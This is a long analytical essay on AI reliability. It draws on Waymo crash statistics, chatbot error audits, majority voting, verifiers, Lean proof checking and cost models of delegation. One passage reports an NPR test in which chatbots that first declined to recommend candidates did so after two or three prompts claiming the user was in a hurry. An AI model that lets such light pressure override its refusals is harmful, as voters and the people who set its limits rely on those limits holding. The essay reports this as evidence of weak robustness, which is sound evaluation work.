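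This apparently steady progress toward another nine could be due to chance. The figures at 170 million miles imply about three serious crashes, and Waymo seems to have had almost none in the next 100 million miles, when human drivers would have had nearly 20. If Waymo's rate hadn't improved at all, it would have had about a one in six chance of no serious crashes over that distance. Some crashes may also be missing, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

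Injury crashes of all kinds are common enough to show a trend, and Waymo's rate has improved little relative to that of human drivers. It was 82% lower at 170 million miles and is still 82% lower. Duane's formula, with a growth rate of 0.5, predicts that the cumulative rate would have fallen by about a fifth since then. A comparison with Waymo's previous update shows that its absolute rate fell slightly between March and June 2026, from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles. But the rate for human drivers fell too, so some of the improvement probably came from driving on safer streets.

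Other drivers may be much of the reason. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, and in many of them another car presumably hit the Waymo from behind. At intersections, where the car's own decisions matter more, Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Even if Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the front-to-rear ones, it would have only 91% fewer than human drivers. An injury crash rate that includes other drivers' errors can therefore level off while the software keeps improving.

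Waymo publishes these data itself, but the crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and the methods have passed peer review. The comparison partly works against Waymo, because companies running driverless cars must report even minor contact, while police never hear about many human crashes. Only the benchmark for injury crashes corrects for this underreporting. On the other hand, the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and leaves out freeways. The cities in the data also have little snow, and the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day.

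The record is strong evidence that a convincing demonstration can come many years before a dependable product. It doesn't show how the effort needed for each nine changed. That would require figures for both effort and failures at every stage, and the crash data begin only after Waymo had achieved most of its nines.

### The cost of proving a nine

A developer that has built a very reliable system still has to show that it is reliable. If a system fails once in every N trials on average, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − 1/N)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3N. So showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in N trials takes about 3N trials with no failures. For four nines, that is about 30,000 trials, and each further nine takes ten times as many. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises from 3N to 4.7N.

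A system also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A system that fails half as often as the target allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 3N trials without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. In practice, developers need a system with almost one more nine of reliability than they want to prove, unless they can run a much longer test.

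Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them for public use.

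Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles, nearly all of them after it opened to the public. That doesn't settle the comparison of death rates, because the calculation requires no deaths and Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo could show a difference in serious crashes much sooner because they are about 20 times as common as deaths and the improvement was far greater than 20%. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in three months in spring 2026. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take 54 years, or 11 years with five times the mileage.

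AI developers can run such tests far more cheaply. They can test an agent 30,000 times in parallel, and no one gets hurt when it fails. The hard part is finding tasks that represent real use and grading them accurately. To prove four nines, developers need a grader that makes mistakes much less than once in 10,000 answers. τ-bench fell far short of that standard because many of its airline tasks were faulty. Running one task thousands of times doesn't help either, since it shows only that the agent can do that task.

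The evidence can also go out of date. Strictly, a test applies only to the version tested, and leading AI companies replace their models every few months. Waymo's cumulative data have the same weakness because they pool miles driven by many versions of its software.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Karpathy thinks self-driving cars took so long to get from demonstration to product because their failures can do so much harm. He accepts that many other jobs don't have that problem, but thinks serious software does, because one mistake could expose millions of people's personal data. Patel estimates that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent with the same rate of serious mistakes per unit of work would make one much sooner, because it writes code all day. But a programmer can test code before anyone uses it, while a driverless car has to act at once and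 can't retry after a collision.

Patel also suggests that much of the time in self-driving went into teaching cars to perceive the world and handle unfamiliar situations. Language models already have much of that general understanding, so adapting one to a new job might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agrees, because he thinks language models still have many gaps. Coding agents improved abruptly a few weeks after the interview, which gives Patel's suggestion some support, at least for work that programmers can check.

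Other delays in self-driving had little to do with reliability. Companies needed permits and insurance, and every new robotaxi is expensive. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), which adds to the cost of each ride. By contrast, running another copy of an AI model takes only computing power. Karpathy says working with "bits" is vastly easier than working with anything physical, and he expects AI to spread faster for that reason.

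Waymo's reliability also partly depends on people. Its cars can ask remote staff for guidance when they are unsure, and Stumpf (2026) notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that a larger fleet needs teleoperators as well as vehicles. Karpathy suspects that these staff do more than the public realizes, though he says he doesn't know the details. An AI agent could also ask people for help, but only if it can tell when it needs it, and newer models made the least progress on discrimination in the Princeton study.

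The well-known examples are also a biased sample. Engineers talk about nines in aviation, telephone networks and self-driving because those industries could not succeed without them. Web search, machine translation and speech recognition spread widely despite noticeable errors, because people could ignore or correct them. Discussions of nines usually leave these technologies out, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how often the last nines hold a technology back. Whether AI research is more like driving or web search depends on how serious the consequences of its errors are.

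Looking only at companies that succeeded can also make nines look cheaper than they are. Waymo is the American company that got furthest, and several well-funded rivals gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. An estimate of cost per nine based on Waymo alone leaves out the billions of dollars those companies spent without reaching the reliability they needed.

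## Errors recorded in deployed systems

Waymo publishes its crashes and the miles its cars have driven, so anyone can calculate a crash rate. Chatbots have no comparable public record. Researchers can grade chatbots' answers to test questions, which gives an error rate but covers few questions. They can also count invented citations in court records, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI. Surveys measure how much people trust the systems. None of these sources tracks the same questions across several generations of models, as a test of whether reliability lags would require. The closest comparisons suggest that answers have improved, but they don't show whether reliability has improved more slowly than capability.

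### The same questions every day

Full Fact's ten-week chatbot test comes closest to measuring consistency in everyday use. Its 22 questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact staff graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency over time and across wordings, and balance on civic questions. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story apparently about the same test, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

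None of the chatbots repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Their recurring faults were more mundane: some gave an old policy or figure as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. In one case, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Asking each question daily for ten weeks produces up to 70 answers per question. If a chatbot gets a question right all 70 times, its error rate on that question is probably no more than about 4%. But repetition doesn't make up for having only 22 questions. If a chatbot always gets 3 of the 22 wrong (14%), the share of all civic questions it gets wrong could be anywhere from 3% to 35%, even if the 22 were a random sample.

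It is also hard to tell why an answer changed between Sunday and Monday. The model may have varied at random, the company may have updated it, or a web page it relied on may have changed. The Princeton group held conditions fixed to rule out most of these causes, which nobody can do with a live product.

Audits can appear to contradict each other because they test different things. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Two days later, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a test by NPR and the rating company NewsGuard that used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically.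 The AI summaries above search results did worse.

### News

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organized a much larger audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

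*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* includes every kind of serious fault in its overall figure, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31% of answers, for example where an assistant attributed a false claim to a broadcaster. Major accuracy errors, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

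Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. If all four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

In an earlier round that the BBC ran by itself in December 2024, 45 of its journalists graded answers to 100 news questions and found significant issues in 51% of the answers (The Decoder, *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*). The EBU and BBC report notes progress in some areas since then, but the fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of it, because the second round added many countries and languages and the first was small. If all four assistants answered every question, the first round had about 400 answers and a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction, nearly as large as the drop.

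The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 study by other researchers, who put 2,100 questions about the day's news to six chatbots over 14 days. Many of the chatbots scored over 90%, but the questions were multiple-choice, which is easier than writing an answer from scratch, so the result can't be treated as a continuation of the EBU's series. Accuracy was lower in Hindi, and it fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise, a weakness also found in laboratory tests of unanswerable questions.

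### Voting

An NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), made the autumn 2026 test of voting information widely known. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The overall error rate was 13.9%, but rates differed widely between products, with a third for Claude and a tenth for ChatGPT. If all seven platforms answered the same number of questions, the four other than Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT had an average error rate of about 7%.

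Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, the interface programmers use to send questions directly to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable. That check was internal, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute.

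Full Fact used APIs for its August test because it couldn't tell which version of a model an app's users were getting. Testers have to choose between testing a known model that may lack the app's safeguards and testing the app itself without knowing which model it is running.

Claude's poor result is surprising, because Anthropic's models were at or near the top of the closed-book AA-Omniscience benchmark that autumn. Voting deadlines change and differ by state, so the answers probably depend more on how a product finds current information than on the information its model learned in training.

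The choice of questions matters about as much as the choice of product. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an AI-written comparison of news coverage, reports that the error rate in the same October study was only 5.1% across all voter questions. Rates in the coverage it compared ranged from 5.1% to almost 40%, but they came from different studies, questions and months. Estimates of how many people use AI also vary widely, from 10% for news to over 60% for any purpose.

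NPR also ran its own test of whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All of them declined at first, but after two or three prompts, often including the claim that the user was in a hurry, four listed candidates suited to the voter's views. Anthropic said Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. OpenAI said the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to treating the result as an error rate, but the result is still evidence of poor robustness, since a small change in the conversation got past most of the refusals.

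Wrong answers don't necessarily leave the public worse informed, because people also find false information elsewhere. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a UK AI Security Institute study of voters around the 2024 general election, reports little evidence that using chatbots made people less informed. About one in eight voters used chatbots to find answers around that election.

### Invented citations in court

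The best-known record of AI errors is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Charlotin says it does not include the wider set of fake citations beyond these cases.

One early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000, partly for failing to check their filing and partly for standing by it. A case enters the database only when a model invents something and a person fails to catch it.

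The following table gives counts from four dates. The first is from MPR News (2025), the second from Charlotin's own page, the third from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the fourth from Vaquill, a legal AI company.

| Date | Cases in the database | New cases per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | 206 | |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 4.0 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
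| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total grew more than tenfold in 15 months, but because it is cumulative, that growth alone doesn't show that the problem is rapidly worsening. Charlotin was adding about five cases a day in both of the last two periods, so the total has risen at a steady rate since May.

Even a rise in new cases per day wouldn't show that AI had become less reliable. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

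recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an uncaught invention × share of those that a court identifies and the database records

Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| | Filings written with AI | Share with an uncaught invention | Share identified and recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1% | 2% | 200 |
| Second year | 5 million | 0.5% | 2% | 500 |
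| Second year, with more alert courts | 5 million | 0.5% | 4% | 1,000 |

If the error rate per filing halved while the number of filings made with AI grew fivefold, the count of recorded errors would rise two and a half times. It would rise five times if judges and opposing lawyers also caught twice as large a share of the invented cases. The count would fall if lawyers started checking every citation before filing, even if the models invented as many as before. The same is true of counts of invented references in research papers.

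Charlotin told NPR in July 2025 that there had been very few cases before that April, so he was finding at most about two a day that spring. The current pace is about two and a half times higher. If lawyers' and litigants' use of AI has grown by more than that, and courts are at least as likely to notice invented material, the error rate per AI-assisted filing has fallen. That may well have happened, but nobody counts those filings.

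Errors in the database are also hard to sort by model. Several early entries list the tool as unidentified or only implied, and a decision can come months after the filing, when the company may have already replaced the model. A direct test avoids these problems and gives a proper error rate, though only for the period tested. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialized legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though these tools look up documents before answering.

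### What users worry about

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 26.7% raised unreliability, a category that included hallucinations, fake citations and the effort of checking answers. It was the most common concern, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

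Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories, so differences of a few points between concerns could partly reflect how it defined those categories. The participants talked about AI in general, but they were volunteers who already used Claude, so people who had given up on chatbots because of their mistakes were unlikely to be among them. Most participants (81%) also said that AI had taken a step toward their hopes for it.

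A single week of interviews can't show a trend. Repeating the survey would show how worry changes over time, but worry may not follow the error rate. As models improve, people may give them more important work and worry more about each mistake. They may also stop noticing mistakes. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice because they miss signs of error or trust the system's judgment over their own.

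### Comparisons across model generations

Voting questions allow the longest comparison, though a rough one. In 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, 26 questions. None of the models gave the correct answer that Texas bars campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at polling places, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. According to Best of AI's summary, which has the same title, about half of all the answers were inaccurate.

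The measured error rate fell from about 50% in 2024 to 13.9% in October 2026, a factor of 3.6. But the October study's error rate varied by a factor of 2.7 depending on whether it counted all voter questions or only those on logistics, so easier questions could explain much of the drop. The 2026 test also covered search products such as Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, whereas the 2024 test covered models. Some real improvement is likely, which would be consistent with other evidence. The International AI Safety Report says that factual recall has improved since 2025 but that leading models still give confident wrong answers "at significant rates".

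A newer model may not improve a product on every measure. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study commissioned by The New York Times, which found that the sources cited by Google's AI Overviews failed to support the answers 37% to 56% of the time, depending on the underlying model. The study used general questions rather than ones about elections.

Full Fact plans to publish more assessments over the next year. If it reuses some of its questions and records which model gave each answer, the series could be the first of these audits to show how consistency changes between model generations.

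Companies can change a product without changing its model. States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google AI in two rounds and reported that, despite improvements, they directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. Between the rounds, in February 2026, Google AI stopped writing summaries in response to election questions in incognito mode and gave only links, according to CyberScoop. Giving only links prevents the product from inventing a deadline, for example, but leaves the voter's question unanswered.

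## Experiments that build reliable systems from unreliable models

A company can make a product more reliable without improving the model inside it, as Google did when it replaced election summaries with links. This is the main reply to the argument that unreliable models will hold back automation. Engineers build dependable computers and networks from parts that sometimes fail, and they can do the same with models by combining several attempts, splitting work into small steps or checking the results. How much these methods help depends mostly on how often separate attempts make the same mistake and how often the checks miss a wrong answer.

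### Voting and shared errors

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each attempt is right 90% of the time and errors are independent. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with each other, three votes produce the right answer with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

Five votes give 99.1% and nine votes give 99.9%, so each additional nine of reliability takes about four more votes. The work per nine is constant, as Karpathy and the Princeton group expect, but very small.

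Shared errors limit how much voting can improve reliability. If every attempt makes the same mistake on 3% of questions, adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 97%.

| Votes | All errors independent | Every attempt wrong on the same 3% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 97.0% |

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a majority vote over three attempts is correct about 35% of the time.

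A model often repeats its errors when it retries a task. On METR's tasks, a model's runs at the same task usually all had the same result, so voting among them could fix little. Polling different models has a similar limit, because their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

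*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer didn't always win the vote. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models alone can't explain the poor result, because a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right 98% of the time if their errors were independent.

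Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any system that selects one of its models' answers has a simple upper limit:

best possible accuracy = 1 − share of questions that every model gets wrong

Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could be more than 94.8% accurate. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all of them would fail only 2.1% of the problems. With 17 shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 may be grading errors, since Chen had to regrade all the answers after an earlier program mis-scored some models. But on the tasks Chen studied, combining models rarely beat using the best one.

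Voting therefore helps most with random errors. In the business workflows of *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Qwen3.8-27B's results varied from run to run, so voting might remove many of its failures. It might remove far fewer of GPT-6 Astra's, because that model mostly failed the same tasks each time.

### A million steps without an error

One experiment shows what voting can do when nearly all errors are slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Cognizant, whose lab led the experiment, notes in its summary *Shattering the Illusion*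 (2025) that reasoning models working alone failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, in an earlier Apple study.

Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without reasoning training, for each move. The prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, which went into the prompt for the next call. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that the model tends to produce such answers when its reasoning has gone wrong.

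If an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of finishing the puzzle is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move, if 0.1% of answers are wrong | Chance of finishing, if 0.1% are wrong | Chance of finishing, if 1% are wrong |
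|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | almost 100% | 99% |

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each move needed at least three answers, so the total exceeded 3.1 million, but few moves needed many more than three. Choosing GPT-4.1 mini over more expensive models saved thousands of dollars.

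This is the strongest evidence against the premise that each extra nine of reliability takes a lot of effort. Requiring a lead of three votes instead of two raises the cost by about half and makes a wrong move a thousand times less likely. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times longer costs slightly more than ten times as much.

However, the task was close to ideal for this method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Everything it needed to know fitted in a short prompt, and each move had one right answer, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches. Few long projects come already divided into steps like these. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good breakdown is an open problem. They report promising early results from a version that finds its own breakdown, but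 they tried it only on multiplying large numbers.

If each vote covers several steps, the vote counts only if every step is right, so the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per vote. For a model that makes an error on 10% of steps, asking for 50 steps at a time would cost about 170 times as much as asking for one at a time.

The run could also fail if the model preferred a wrong answer on even one of the million moves, because more voting would make that answer more likely to win. One move took 18 rounds of voting, so the experiment came closer to this failure than its perfect score suggests. The first two answers to a move were also both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, although discarding long and badly formatted answers removed many of these cases.

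### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Giving each move to a fresh call also keeps the model from seeing its own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

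The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with their own, to control how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Very large models handled a long history almost perfectly if it was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. This effect would make the hazard rate rise during a task, as it also appeared to do in some of Zhao's results.

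Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, however, were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They may also have worked out each turn afresh because they could no longer see their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier history also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully stop past mistakes from lowering their accuracy.

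Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't use reasoning, could do only a few, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model based on it, could do over 100. With at least 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120 and GPT-5 could do 2,176. If each model's error rate was constant across steps, Gemini made one error in about 540 steps and GPT-5 made one in about 9,800. That is a difference of more than one nine of reliability between two leading models from the same year.

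Majority voting over whole answers extended the length only slightly. This fits Meyerson and colleagues' calculation that voting becomes inefficient when each vote covers many steps.

A drawback of fresh calls is that if the current state is already wrong, the model has no record of how that happened. *LEAD* (2026), which tests this method on Towers of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, describes how each call receives only the current state, without the history. An agent that remembers what it did could do better in work where mistakes are easy to undo.

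### Verifiers that pass wrong answers

Two correct programs or reports rarely match word for word, so voting on them is difficult. A system can instead generate an answer, run a verifier and try again until something passes. Suppose a share a of the answers are right, and the verifier passes a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

accuracy of accepted answers = at ÷ (at + (1 − a)f)

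Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted answers are right. More retries don't raise that percentage, because each new attempt has the same chances as the last. The table shows how the accuracy of accepted answers depends on the model and the verifier.

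| Wrong answers that the verifier passes | Model right 10% of the time | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 92% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

When most accepted answers are already right, making the verifier ten times stricter on wrong answers adds about one nine.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on programming problems. They let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on that code. Code from weaker models was more likely to pass the standard tests and fail the thorough ones. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

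Retrying can also make the accepted answers worse, because the problems that need many retries tend to be hard. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on half of its problems and 1% of the time on the rest, and the verifier again passes 5% of wrong answers. After one attempt per problem, 87% of accepted answers are right. If the model retries until every problem has an accepted answer, that share falls to 56%, because most of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for wrong code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero.

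Those models are long out of date. Today's models are right far more often on the first attempt, which by itself moves a system toward the right-hand side of the table. But the formula still applies, and later studies show that using another model as the verifier doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues found that when a model judges a less accurate one, it overestimates that model's accuracy, because it marks wrong answers as right if it would have given the same answers.

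Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two verifiers both accept a false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one verifier accepts 5% of false claims and another accepts 10%, both would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, close to the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured, both would accept 2.5%. For the model that is right 10% of the time, adding the second verifier would raise the accuracy of accepted answers from 69% to 96% if errors were independent, but only to 82% with that correlation.

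Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models from a set of 15 open models on true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's 2026 finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two. Their own experiments used fixed claims, and they suspect that errors overlap more when one model judges text another wrote.

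### Proof checkers

The limit on retries disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Every accepted answer is then right, however rarely the model succeeds, and more attempts can only raise the chance of getting one. This is why Stroebl and colleagues named proof checkers as the exception to their argument.

The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the theorem lists every finite simple group, the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version of the proof in Lean on October 26. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, wrote its 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

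People had already written the proof, so the agents had a plan to follow, as the model did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Axiom divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. But human proofs skip steps that readers find obvious, while Lean requires every step, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains. The agents therefore had to work out many of the missing steps themselves, and Lean could reject each mistake before anything else depended on it.

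That matters because these proofs depend on long chains of results. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a separate project at Tsinghua University that formalized four major theorems from the classification. Its longest chain, in which each result depends on the one before, had 458 levels. If each level had a 99% chance of being right and nobody checked it, the whole chain would have only about a 1% chance of being right.

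Axiom's work also exposed errors in the human proof. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but the company called 34 of them noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网, a step in a 1986 argument by Walter was false, and the group PSL₂(49) was a counterexample. The agents' proof takes a different route, which required a new theorem. The classification survived, but this flaw had been in the published proof for 40 years. On this task, the AI system with its checker was more reliable than expert authors and reviewers.

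Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what people had in mind. If someone defined the list of simple groups too broadly, a theorem that every simple group is on the list could be true but nearly worthless. A more ordinary problem is that the formal statement may cover only part of the result. In the Lean community (2024) chat, a member pointed out that an existing formal statement of the classification gave only the harder half, that every finite simple group is on the list. It omitted the other half, that every group on the list is simple and, as another member added, finite.

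In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe their theorem as showing that every finite simple group is one of the listed types. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) instead constructs groups on the list and proves that they are simple. By September, that project had covered eight infinite families and 15 of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no family.

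People still have to check that a formal statement is the intended one, but this is much less work than checking the proof. For a single theorem, they need to read only the final statement and the definitions it relies on, and Lean can check the millions of other lines. A library takes more work, because people will use many of its statements separately. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a 16-million-line version of a standard reference on algebraic geometry, with tags linking every formal statement to the original text so that readers can compare them. The Tsinghua system sends doubtful cases to people.

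Most work has no formal statement to check. Nobody can yet formally state what it means for a report to represent its sources fairly, or for an experiment to measure what it was meant to measure. A person or another model still has to judge these things. A person's time is expensive, and another model may make the same mistakes as whoever produced the work.

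## Economic models of when reliability limits automation

An AI system that fails most of the time can still save money if a person checks its work. If nobody checks, a system may need to be 99%, 99.9% or more reliable. The reliability required depends on the cost of checking and the cost of an unnoticed error.

### When delegating a task pays

Suppose a task costs 100 if a person does it, an AI attempt costs 5 and a check costs 20. If the check catches every failure and the person then redoes the task, the average cost of delegating is

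5 + 20 + 100 × failure rate

This is less than 100 as long as the AI succeeds more than 25% of the time.

Now suppose nobody checks, and every undetected error costs 10,000. The average cost becomes

5 + 10,000 × failure rate

which is less than 100 only if the AI succeeds more than about 99% of the time. Even that bar is too low, because the company could also delegate the task and keep the check. Dropping the check saves 20 per task but turns each failure from a redo costing 100 into a loss of 10,000. It pays only if the failure rate is below 20 ÷ 9,900, or 0.2%.

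| Cost of an undetected error | Unchecked AI beats a person above | Dropping the check pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 97.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.05% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.998% |

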